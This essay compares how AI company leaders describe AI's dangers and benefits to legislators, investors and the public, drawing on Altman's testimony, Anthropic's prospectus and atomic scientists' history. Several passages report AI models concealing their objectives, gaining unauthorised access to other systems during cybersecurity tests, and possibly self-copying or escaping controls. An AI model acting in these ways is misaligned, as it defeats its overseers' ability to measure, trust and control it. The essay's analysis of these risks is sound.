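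An optimist can send a costly signal too. Suppose an AI company signed a contract to pay $500 billion if its models caused a disaster on an agreed scale, and backed it with insurance or assets. A chief executive who put the chance of such a disaster at 0.1% would expect the promise to cost $0.5 billion, while one who put it at 10% would expect it to cost $50 billion. Only someone who really thought the danger was small would sign. The contract could cover the cyberattacks and engineered diseases that leaders also warn about, though not extinction. Altman made no such offer with his reassurances in 2024 and 2025.

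## Different messages for different audiences

A leader who tells each audience only part of what he believes can mislead people without lying or changing his mind. The imaginary chief executive Jones did this when she promised investors abundance without mentioning that she put the chance of catastrophe at 4%.

But nobody tells every audience everything, so it helps to separate three kinds of behaviour. Suppose Henry, who runs an AI company, thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

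- **Choosing what to stress.** Henry talks to cancer doctors about new drugs and to security officials about engineered plagues. Neither group is worse informed about the decisions it has to make.
- **Omission.** Henry asks legislators to drop a safety rule and doesn't mention the 15%. Everything he says is true, but he has left out something they need.
- **Incompatible claims.** Henry tells legislators on Monday that the risk is 15% and investors on Tuesday that it is below 1%.

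We should first ask whether both of Henry's statements could follow from the same beliefs. If they couldn't, he misled somebody, unless he learned something on Monday night that changed his mind. If they could, we still have to ask whether either audience would probably have decided differently after hearing what he told the other.

An odd enough belief can reconcile almost any two statements, so the test is too easy to pass unless the belief is one the speaker has stated or would be willing to state. The statements should also be close in time.

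### Why interested speakers convey less

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a theory of what others later called **cheap talk**, meaning statements that a speaker loses nothing by making and that listeners can't check. They showed that a speaker conveys less information when his interests differ from his audience's, even if the audience knows exactly how they differ.

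Suppose Henry knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a senator thinks every level equally likely. She wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, and he wants them 10 points looser. If she took his figures at face value, he would report a danger of 60 as 50. She knows this, so she would add 10 to whatever he said. He would then have to say 40, and as each kept adjusting to the other, his exact figures would soon be useless to her.

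Henry can still inform the senator by using rougher words. Say he calls the danger "severe" if it is above 70 and "moderate" otherwise. When the senator hears "moderate", she knows only that the danger is between 0 and 70, so she sets the rules at the midpoint, 35. When she hears "severe", she sets them at 85. If the danger is 80, Henry wants rules of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so he truthfully says "severe". If the danger is 60, he wants rules of 50, which is closer to 35, so he truthfully says "moderate". She can believe him, but she learns only whether the danger is above 70.

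If Henry wanted the rules 25 or more points looser, he would say "moderate" whatever the danger was, and she would learn nothing. If he wanted the same rules she does, he could give her the number. So we should expect a vague warning from an executive who is honest but has something to lose from regulation.

Henry might prefer to exaggerate AI's power to investors. In 1989, the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a speaker can be more believable when two audiences listen at once, because an exaggeration that pleases one may hurt him with the other. That is a reason to trust a public essay somewhat more than a private briefing.

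AI leaders have some legal reason to be truthful in testimony and share prospectuses, because a witness who knowingly lies to Congress commits a crime and investors can sue a company that misleads them. But vague statements are much harder to punish than false ones.

### What Altman told lawmakers

Altman spoke to many audiences in the first half of 2023. Shin (2023) collected some of his remarks from those months in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, and the table lists them alongside two other statements.

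| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Altman said or signed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | A venture-capital event | The bad case is "lights-out for all of us" |
| 16 May | A Senate subcommittee | "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" |
| 24 May | An audience in London | OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act |
| 30 May | The public | The extinction statement |
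| Early June | An event in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI's decisions about superintelligence might look very strange to stock-market investors |
| 7 June | A newspaper's event | He lost sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT had already been "really bad" |

Altman warned venture capitalists of "lights-out" but told senators only that AI could go "quite wrong". This suggests he wasn't trying to frighten legislators into action, since he would presumably have saved his starkest words for them.

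Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. The 2015 post was about machines wiping people out, but Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, later pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and two weeks later he signed a statement about extinction.

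These statements pass the test, because extinction is a significant harm. But the senators were considering how strictly to regulate the technology, and one of them had just misread Altman's best-known warning. Altman didn't correct the mistake, which was a fairly mild omission. He did ask for licences, and he gave a model that could copy itself and escape "into the wild" as an example of what a licensing agency should test for. He would be unlikely to have mentioned that if he were trying to hide the danger.

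His dealings with Europe are harder to excuse. At the same hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with the Senate to regulate them. A month later, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act. It argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, and that the law should not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk.

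The licence and the lobbying can be consistent if one believes that very capable future models need strict rules and the models already on sale do not. Altman had said roughly this in public, and the licence he proposed was for models above a threshold of capability. Still, Durbin was praising a company for its attitude to regulation without knowing how it had behaved when a real law threatened its products, which he would surely have wanted to know.

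Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get the government's approval before releasing a model, and asked for a light-touch federal framework. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, in which he proposed licensing, a kind of prior approval. He might have had only the most dangerous models in mind in 2023 and ordinary releases in 2025, or he might have changed his mind. His audience had also changed, and each time he asked for roughly what the hearing's chairman already supported. Blumenthal favoured licensing in 2023, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, wanted as little regulation as possible.

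### What Anthropic told investors

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made fun of the lawyers who would have to describe AI's dangers to investors. Its imaginary prospectus offered "no guarantee" that a company's products would not cause civilisation to collapse. Anthropic's real prospectus used similar language. The Straits Times reported on 29 September that the company planned to tell investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the prospectus published on 26 October contained those words.

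According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models perform more and more of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said the models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that an accident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

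So Anthropic warned its investors as well as the public. Mills counts 69,800 words in its risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But the length is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because shareholders can sue a company for hiding a risk and hardly ever for listing too many. A company with good lawyers will therefore mention extinction whether its leaders put the chance at 25% or at one in a million.

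The wording of Anthropic's S-1 is more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". That is true, but a reader could take it to mean a few nervous employees, when the company's chief executive had put the chance of things going really badly at one in four.

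*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic warned that a flaw in one model could pass undetected into its successors. Anthropic said that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected" as a result. Someone worried about losing control of AI would name a different consequence. The website The State of AI had predicted that such dangers would be described as financial risks, because there is no settled way to tell investors that they might die, and lawyers write risk factors to warn them that they might lose money.

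Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. That seems a better remedy than lengthening the first, because the risk of extinction has little effect on the price of a share. If a share pays $8 a year forever and investors want a return of 8%, it is worth $100. With a 10% chance per decade, or about 1.05% a year, that everyone dies and the payments stop, it is still worth about $87. That is a fall of 13%, and Anthropic's shares moved by more than that in a single day in November.

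Investors concentrated on things other than existential risk. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quotes the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, who argued against a very high valuation because Anthropic had promised to buy $637 billion of computing and had no guarantee that its customers would stay. His argument about the shares could hold even if Evan Hubinger is right about extinction. A legislator has a different decision to make, and should care far more than an investor about the same sentence on existential risk.

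Anthropic's planned pitch to investors was reportedly as dramatic as its warnings. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the company was likely to describe a market worth more than $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Because the report preceded the pitch, Anthropic may have settled on a different figure. A market that large is compatible with the grave danger Anthropic warns of, since both assume immensely powerful AI.

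Recursive self-improvement is a harder case. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Four weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

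Both messages follow from the belief that a company can't safely fall behind but that all companies should slow down together. Amodei has said this often, and Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so investors could have learned of this position. Anthropic also states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, which gave investors notice that it might not put their profits first. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The messages differ only in emphasis, but the difference is large, since some investors were paying for an acceleration that the chief executive wanted the law to restrain.

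### What the courts have brought out

Lawsuits let outsiders compare what leaders said in public with what they wrote in private. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and the dispute made years of messages public.

Some of them support the leaders' sincerity. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He had published his warning about the end of humanity three months earlier, so he was worried in private as well as in public. The email also shows that "others will build it anyway" was a reason for founding OpenAI, not an excuse he thought of afterwards.

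Other messages leave out relevant information. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders announced that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Nothing in the announcement was false, and Sutskever favored later secrecy partly for safety reasons. But the email would have been relevant to a researcher deciding whether to turn down Google in order to work in the open.

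The closest thing to an incompatible claim concerns OpenAI's structure. In late 2017, while the founders were debating whether to set up a for-profit company, Greg Brockman wrote in private notes that a commitment to the nonprofit would have been a lie if they made the change three months later. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context. Brockman was at least applying the right test by asking whether what they were about to say was consistent with their plans. But the notes are about money and control, and they don't show that anybody at OpenAI gave a false account of AI's dangers.

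A second lawsuit uses the public warnings as evidence. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, and that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described recursive self-improvement to investors as part of its business.

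The plaintiffs point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' own statements that AI might destroy humanity. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat developing products "that could kill us all" as inevitable. The plaintiffs also adapt their message to their audience. Public Citizen, one of the four groups, put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the title of its press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). More readers will find those threats believable than extinction.

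No court had ruled by mid-November, and no company had filed a response. Their responses will be a good test of coherence. A company could argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown an immediate injury, or that Congress should decide rather than a judge, without contradicting any warning its chief executive has given. But if it argued that talk of extinction was speculation no reasonable person would act on, it would contradict a leader who has asked governments to act on it.

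### Why a familiar number caused a shock

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his resignation post he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post drew more than 110 million views within days.

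Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, then publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

People who followed the subject had heard similar figures from Hinton, Musk and Amodei for years. Axios attributed the shock partly to the way researchers talk. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for "we really don't know", but a passenger who heard that figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane.

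A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3% chance of dying before the age of 50. Hubinger's warning implied that AI might be about three times as likely to kill her over the next ten years as all diseases, accidents and crimes combined, and that it would kill her children too. Researchers who argue about whether the risk is 5% or 50% can easily forget that even 5% would be appalling.

He was also much more specific than the chief executives had been, naming both an event and a date. He was supporting a colleague who had just accused their employer of recklessness, which is an unusual way to seek publicity. Some people did call it fear marketing ahead of the share sale, as Axios noted, while others thought it a terrible blunder by a company that needed investors.

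Some outsiders heard Hubinger's number as something closer to a threat. The title of Newport's response, *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, captures that reaction, although the essay itself soberly explains how AI agents work. Hubinger meant the number as a forecast, but people reasonably react differently when the person giving the odds works for a company that is building the thing he fears.

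The two posts probably taught most of their 110 million viewers little about AI itself, but showed them that the people building it believed the warnings, which many had taken for science fiction or salesmanship. That is why a number could be old news in San Francisco and still alarm legislators in Washington, who had been hearing mostly about jobs, chips and China.

### Where the usual defence fails

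Leaders can reply that every competent speaker adapts to an audience. A doctor can describe a tumour differently to a surgeon and to a frightened child without being hypocritical. Senators ask about elections and jobs, investors ask about revenue, and both would soon stop listening to a chief executive who answered every question by talking about extinction. This is a good defence of most of what Altman and Amodei have said.

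It fails when the missing part bears on a decision the audience is about to make. The doctor may spare the child the survival statistics, but she must give them to the parents, who have to sign the consent form. Blumenthal's committee was in the parents' position, as were the researchers who joined OpenAI because it promised to be open.

The defence is also weaker when the speaker can see that his listeners have misunderstood him. A speaker can't anticipate every false impression, but Blumenthal stated his aloud, and Altman could have corrected it in one sentence.

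Leaders might add that they hid nothing, because anyone could look up Altman's 2015 posts or Amodei's percentages. That does distinguish them from someone who privately tells investors one thing and tells legislators another. But the reaction to Hubinger suggests that making such views public does little to inform people, since millions were astonished to hear figures that had been public for years. A witness knows that a senator with five minutes for questions will not have read a 20,000-word essay.

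A leader could meet most of these objections with little effort by telling every audience, in the same two sentences, what he thinks might happen, how likely it is and by when. He could then talk about whatever interests each audience. Hubinger gave all three in a single post, and the response to it may explain why chief executives prefer not to do the same.

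## Atomic scientists who warned of war and promised plenty

Like AI leaders today, nuclear scientists promised plenty and warned of mass death from the same discovery. They did so for much of the twentieth century, and enough time has passed to see how their forecasts turned out. Some also wrote secret reports or later explained themselves, which makes it easier to judge whether they believed both the promises and the warnings.

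### Soddy, Wells and Szilard

In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford discovered that radioactive atoms change from one element into another. They soon realised that atoms must hold enormous amounts of energy. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Images of nuclear energy* that within a year Soddy was saying that anyone who could release this energy "could destroy the earth if he chose".

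In *The Interpretation of Radium*, Soddy (1909) imagined that people with atomic energy could "transform a desert continent, thaw the frozen poles" and turn the whole world into a Garden of Eden. On the same page he supposed that they might lose it all "by a single mistake" and have to begin civilisation again. Neither passage was quite a forecast, because he was describing a lost race that he half-seriously suggested had lived before ours. But he also told readers that they could reasonably hope to control atomic energy one day, though probably not soon.

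The First World War made Soddy much gloomier. *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove, 1989) describes a 1915 lecture in which he asked his audience to imagine being able to release the energy in radioactive material as fast as they liked. A pound of it could do the work of 150 tons of coal or 150 tons of dynamite. He now thought that mass destruction was the more likely result and that humanity was "not yet fit to be trusted" even with the powers it already had.

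Soddy had good reasons for changing his mind. The war showed that a professor of history had been wrong to assure him in 1900 that there would never be another, and that science had not made war too terrible to fight, as some people had thought. He had also seen chemists use a fertiliser-making process to make explosives. He then avoided research that might have brought atomic energy closer, so his actions changed along with his forecast.

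By then H. G. Wells had turned Soddy's book into a novel, *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914). Its great war comes in 1956, when aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on more than two hundred cities. The survivors set up a world government, atomic energy does most of the work, and most people become artists. Destruction comes before plenty in this story because only the war frightens rulers into creating the government that makes plenty possible. In a 1921 preface, Wells conceded that the First World War had not had this effect. He suggested that perhaps the disaster "has not been vast enough yet", but he could have given that explanation after any war that left survivors.

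The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. According to Ornaverum's *World Set Free*, he later wrote that it showed him "what the liberation of atomic energy on a large scale would mean". In September 1933 he thought of a way to release this energy, through a chain reaction in which each splitting atom makes others split. He tried to keep the idea secret, but in 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, he helped persuade President Franklin Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously. In 1944 he and Enrico Fermi applied for a patent on the first nuclear reactor.

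Szilard feared the bomb, but he helped start the project that built it because he thought somebody worse might build it first. AI founders give the same reason for their work. He also co-invented the nuclear reactor, which was supposed to bring plenty.

### The campaign for international control

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, Szilard and six colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wrote a secret report for the War Department. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning, because doing so would start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to prevent one. It suggested demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Without an agreement, the only other protection the scientists could think of for the United States was to break up its big cities and scatter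 the people and factories.

They also promised benefits. If governments agreed not to make bombs, the wartime plants could produce power and large quantities of radioactive materials. But the scientists saw a conflict between the promise and the warning. The simplest way to prevent an arms race was to ration uranium so strictly that no country had enough for a bomb, which would also rule out nuclear power. They were prepared to give up power because rationing would still allow the production of radioactive materials for medicine and industry, which they considered the main benefit. If countries trusted each other more, they could have power too, as long as inspectors tracked every pound of uranium.

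Altman and Brockman made a similar choice in November 2026, when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Franck's committee was more specific, naming both the safeguard and the benefit that would be lost by adopting it.

The committee first gave its warning in secret, which is good evidence that it was sincere. Its members were not trying to raise money or impress the public, and they annoyed the people they worked for. They did find a public use for the report later, when scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the seven, asked the army to release it in January 1946, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy.

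The committee's actions are harder to assess. Its members said they had hurried to build the bomb because they feared Germany would, but Germany had surrendered a month earlier. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Franck's colleagues stayed and argued against a surprise attack. They may have hoped for more influence from inside, but nobody with the power to decide took their advice.

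After Hiroshima the scientists appealed to the public. In March 1946 their new federation published *One World or None*, a book of essays by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York. Another contributor wrote about power from reactors. According to Weart, scientists at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's team had designed the bomb, sent lumps of sand fused by the first test to the mayors of 42 cities. He thinks they deliberately made the story more frightening because they believed frightened people would try to prevent war.

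The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that this plan backfired, since a frightened public could support a bigger American arsenal just as easily as a world government. He also thought that talk of atomic plenty helped soothe people. So both fear and hope were politically useful, but Franck's committee had expressed both in secret, before either could sway voters.

In the same month as the scientists' book, the State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed that an international agency run the uranium mines and every dangerous plant, with countries free to do the rest. Because only the agency could lawfully own such a plant, inspectors who found a government building one would not have to work out what it was for. The report acknowledged that the plan would speed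 up the end of America's monopoly. The United States later added tougher conditions, the Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, and the talks failed.

David Lilienthal, a lawyer and not a scientist, was the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the weapons and the reactors. He travelled the country promising peaceful benefits from atomic energy, and Power Magazine recounts that he opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In *Change, Hope, and the Bomb* (1963), he admitted that the benefits had fallen far short of the promises. He and his colleagues had been convinced that a discovery that had produced such a terrible weapon had to have a great peaceful use too, and he thought this had led them into wishful thinking.

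Lilienthal's admission is the best evidence that something like guilt inflated the promises. He believed what he said in the 1940s, but partly because he needed it to be true. AI leaders may feel the same temptation, since anyone who thinks their work might kill everyone has a strong motive to believe that it will also cure cancer.

### "Atoms for Peace" and "too cheap to meter"

The Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953) is the text of President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations that December. He said a single air group could now carry more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in the Second World War, and he spoke of "civilization destroyed". He then proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world".

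Franck's committee had wanted control first and plenty afterwards. Eisenhower reversed the order, and considered his plan's ability to begin without worldwide inspections a great virtue. He was open about wanting to use hope for political ends, saying he wished to hasten the day when fear of the atom would begin to disappear.

He also said he wanted to start reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. His actions did not fit that part of his proposal, since America's own stockpile grew from around 1,000 warheads to around 20,000 during his presidency. This does not show that he was insincere about peaceful power, because he could have believed that weapons would deter an attack while reactors built trust.

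The most famous promise of the period came from Lewis Strauss, a former banker who chaired the AEC after Lilienthal. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected famine to end, disease to decline, and people to live far longer. Amodei made very similar predictions 70 years later.

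People still argue about what Strauss meant. In 1980 an industry group maintained that he meant fusion, which joins atoms, not fission, which splits them and powers today's reactors. The AEC's fusion programme was still secret in 1954, so he could not have named it. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds no support for this defence in Strauss's papers. The rest of the speech was about fission. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he discussed fusion in public in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

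Wellock's evidence is convincing. He also notes that Strauss told the audience he was speaking for himself, and that power companies were unhappy with the phrase. One executive called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff.

Strauss called his list "the forecast for an age of peace", so his promise was conditional on peace, though few people who quote it include the condition. The condition has been partly met, since the great powers have not fought a nuclear war, but electricity is still metered. A promise of plenty if people avoid disaster can fail even when they avoid it.

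### Weinberg's "Faustian bargain"

The physicist Alvin Weinberg helped design the wartime reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and later ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a 1971 speech, published the next year, he told fellow scientists, "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society" (quoted in HiLobrow's *Alvin Weinberg*, 2010). In the legend, Faust sells his soul to the devil for knowledge and power. In Weinberg's version, the scientists offered an almost limitless source of clean energy, and in return society had to supply "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to (quoted in *Nuclear Green*, 2010).

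Weinberg worried more about accidents than war. His 1979 article *Nuclear Energy* used an official study's estimate that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a meltdown that released significant radioactivity. With 100 reactors, the world could expect one such accident every 200 years. With 10,000, enough to make nuclear power the world's main source of energy, it could expect one every two years. The plenty he hoped for required thousands of reactors, so it would make accidents more frequent.

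Weinberg thought the public would not tolerate an accident every two years, so each reactor would have to become much safer. He wanted companies to group reactors on remote sites and treat the operators as an elite. A nuclear plant superintendent then earned about $40,000 a year, while a transatlantic jumbo jet pilot earned $100,000.

Of all these people, Weinberg most clearly held both views and explained how they were connected. He also revised his estimate of the risk of accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, writing that experts had probably underestimated it because they had not allowed enough for human error. HiLobrow reports that the Nixon administration had fired him in 1973 for not supporting the reactor design it preferred.

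Critics can object that Weinberg exaggerated what society must give in return for nuclear power. Nuclear Green argues that the molten-salt reactor, which his own laboratory developed, could have made the bargain obsolete. Weinberg never gave up the promise. In *New Life for Nuclear Power* (Weinberg 2003), written in his late eighties, he proposed 500 nuclear parks around the world. He wrote that countries would have to extend the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and surrender some sovereignty to keep the parks from spreading weapons.

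### What happened

Postwar writers often described humanity as at a crossroads, with one road leading to destruction and the other to an atomic golden age. Weart observes that the world took neither road and went "cross country between them". Many AI forecasters also expect an outcome between the two extremes.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Franck's committee, 1945: rivals would need three or four years to overcome America's head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
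| Franck's committee, 1945: radioactive materials would be the main benefit | Radiation treatment has saved millions of lives |
| *One World or None*, 1946: world government or ruin | Neither |
| Eisenhower, 1953: abundant electricity for areas that lacked it | About 30 countries have nuclear power, few of them poor |
| Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter | Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, and new plants are expensive |

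The modest forecasts were the most accurate. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. But nuclear power is still useful because it produces large amounts of electricity with very little carbon dioxide.

The official risk estimate that Weinberg used can also be checked against the record, because it gave a rate for a specific event. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, in which the estimate implied one serious release. At least four reactors have had one, including one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three that melted down at Fukushima in 2011, though Chernobyl's was of a different type from those in the study. The estimate was too optimistic, but by less than the factor of ten that the study's lead author had said it might be wrong by.

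The warnings of war are much harder to judge. The United States and the Soviet Union each built enough weapons to destroy the other even after suffering an attack. This threat of retaliation, called deterrence, probably helped to prevent a war, and so did luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly guessed that a report of five American missiles was a false alarm.

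If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the Soviet test, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would have been about 46%. At 0.1% a year it would have been about 93%, only twice as high, so the absence of nuclear war does little to show which figure is right. At 5% a year it would have been 2%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was almost certain within a generation, but only weak evidence against the view that it was a serious danger.

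The scientists' warnings may also have hurt the prospects of the nuclear power they promised. Weart argues that fear of bombs and fallout had spread to civilian reactors by about 1970, and that opponents were often really protesting against military and industrial authority. He was writing in the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power, and high costs would have held the industry back anyway. Slovic (1994), in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power*, quotes Weinberg's 1976 observation that the pioneers of nuclear power had not foreseen the question of public acceptance.

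### How far the comparison with AI holds

Altman has compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, as journalists often do. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports a similar comparison by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark recalled a scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which scientists watch the military take their creation away. He thought some chief executives were beginning to feel that they, too, were losing control of what they had built.

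The scene is a poor match in one respect, because Oppenheimer worked for the government and the army was collecting something it had ordered and paid for. Altman, Amodei and Musk run companies that own their models. If they lose control, it may be to competitors, shareholders or the AI systems themselves.

Ownership also affects how far we should trust the promises. The people making the grandest promises about AI stand to profit from them, whereas Franck's committee had no nuclear company to sell shares in, and the government owned the patent on Szilard and Fermi's reactor. American law made nuclear energy a government monopoly in 1946 and did not let private companies own power stations until 1954. Even then, the grandest promise came from an official, and the companies called it a myth.

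Another difference is that bombs and reactors are separate devices, whereas a single AI model might design both a medicine and a poison, depending on what its user asks for. Most power stations use uranium that is too dilute to explode like a bomb, and many countries have reactors but no nuclear weapons. The separation isn't complete, since reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs, but Weinberg pointed out that most bomb material came from reactors built to make it.

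A physicist in 1946 could therefore promise cheap power and warn of war without contradiction, because the promise and the warning were about different machines. An AI leader has to explain how the same system can be powerful enough to deliver abundance and safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Pillay it was odd to think AI would be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not to escape its controls. An aligned system would not try to escape, but the promise of abundance then depends on alignment, and the promise of cheap electricity had no comparable condition.

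Governments could also control the material. Every atomic bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh both. Advanced computer chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But a finished model is a file, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing. Hassabis has called for new international bodies to monitor AI, along the lines of CERN, the European physics laboratory. A body like the one in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have to separate dangerous work from safe work, which is much easier with uranium than with a general-purpose model.

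Deterrence may not carry over to AI either. It works on governments because they have cities to lose. It might discourage one country from attacking another with AI, but it would do little to stop a terrorist, and nobody knows whether it would restrain a superintelligence with its own aims. So the fact that the world has survived nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that it will survive AI.

In another way, AI leaders are better placed than the atomic scientists were. When Franck's committee wrote its report, the bomb was weeks from its first test and belonged to an army at war. The committee's members could only write to the officials in charge. The head of an AI company can delay a model himself, as Amodei did in November 2026, so he has less excuse than Szilard had for only warning.
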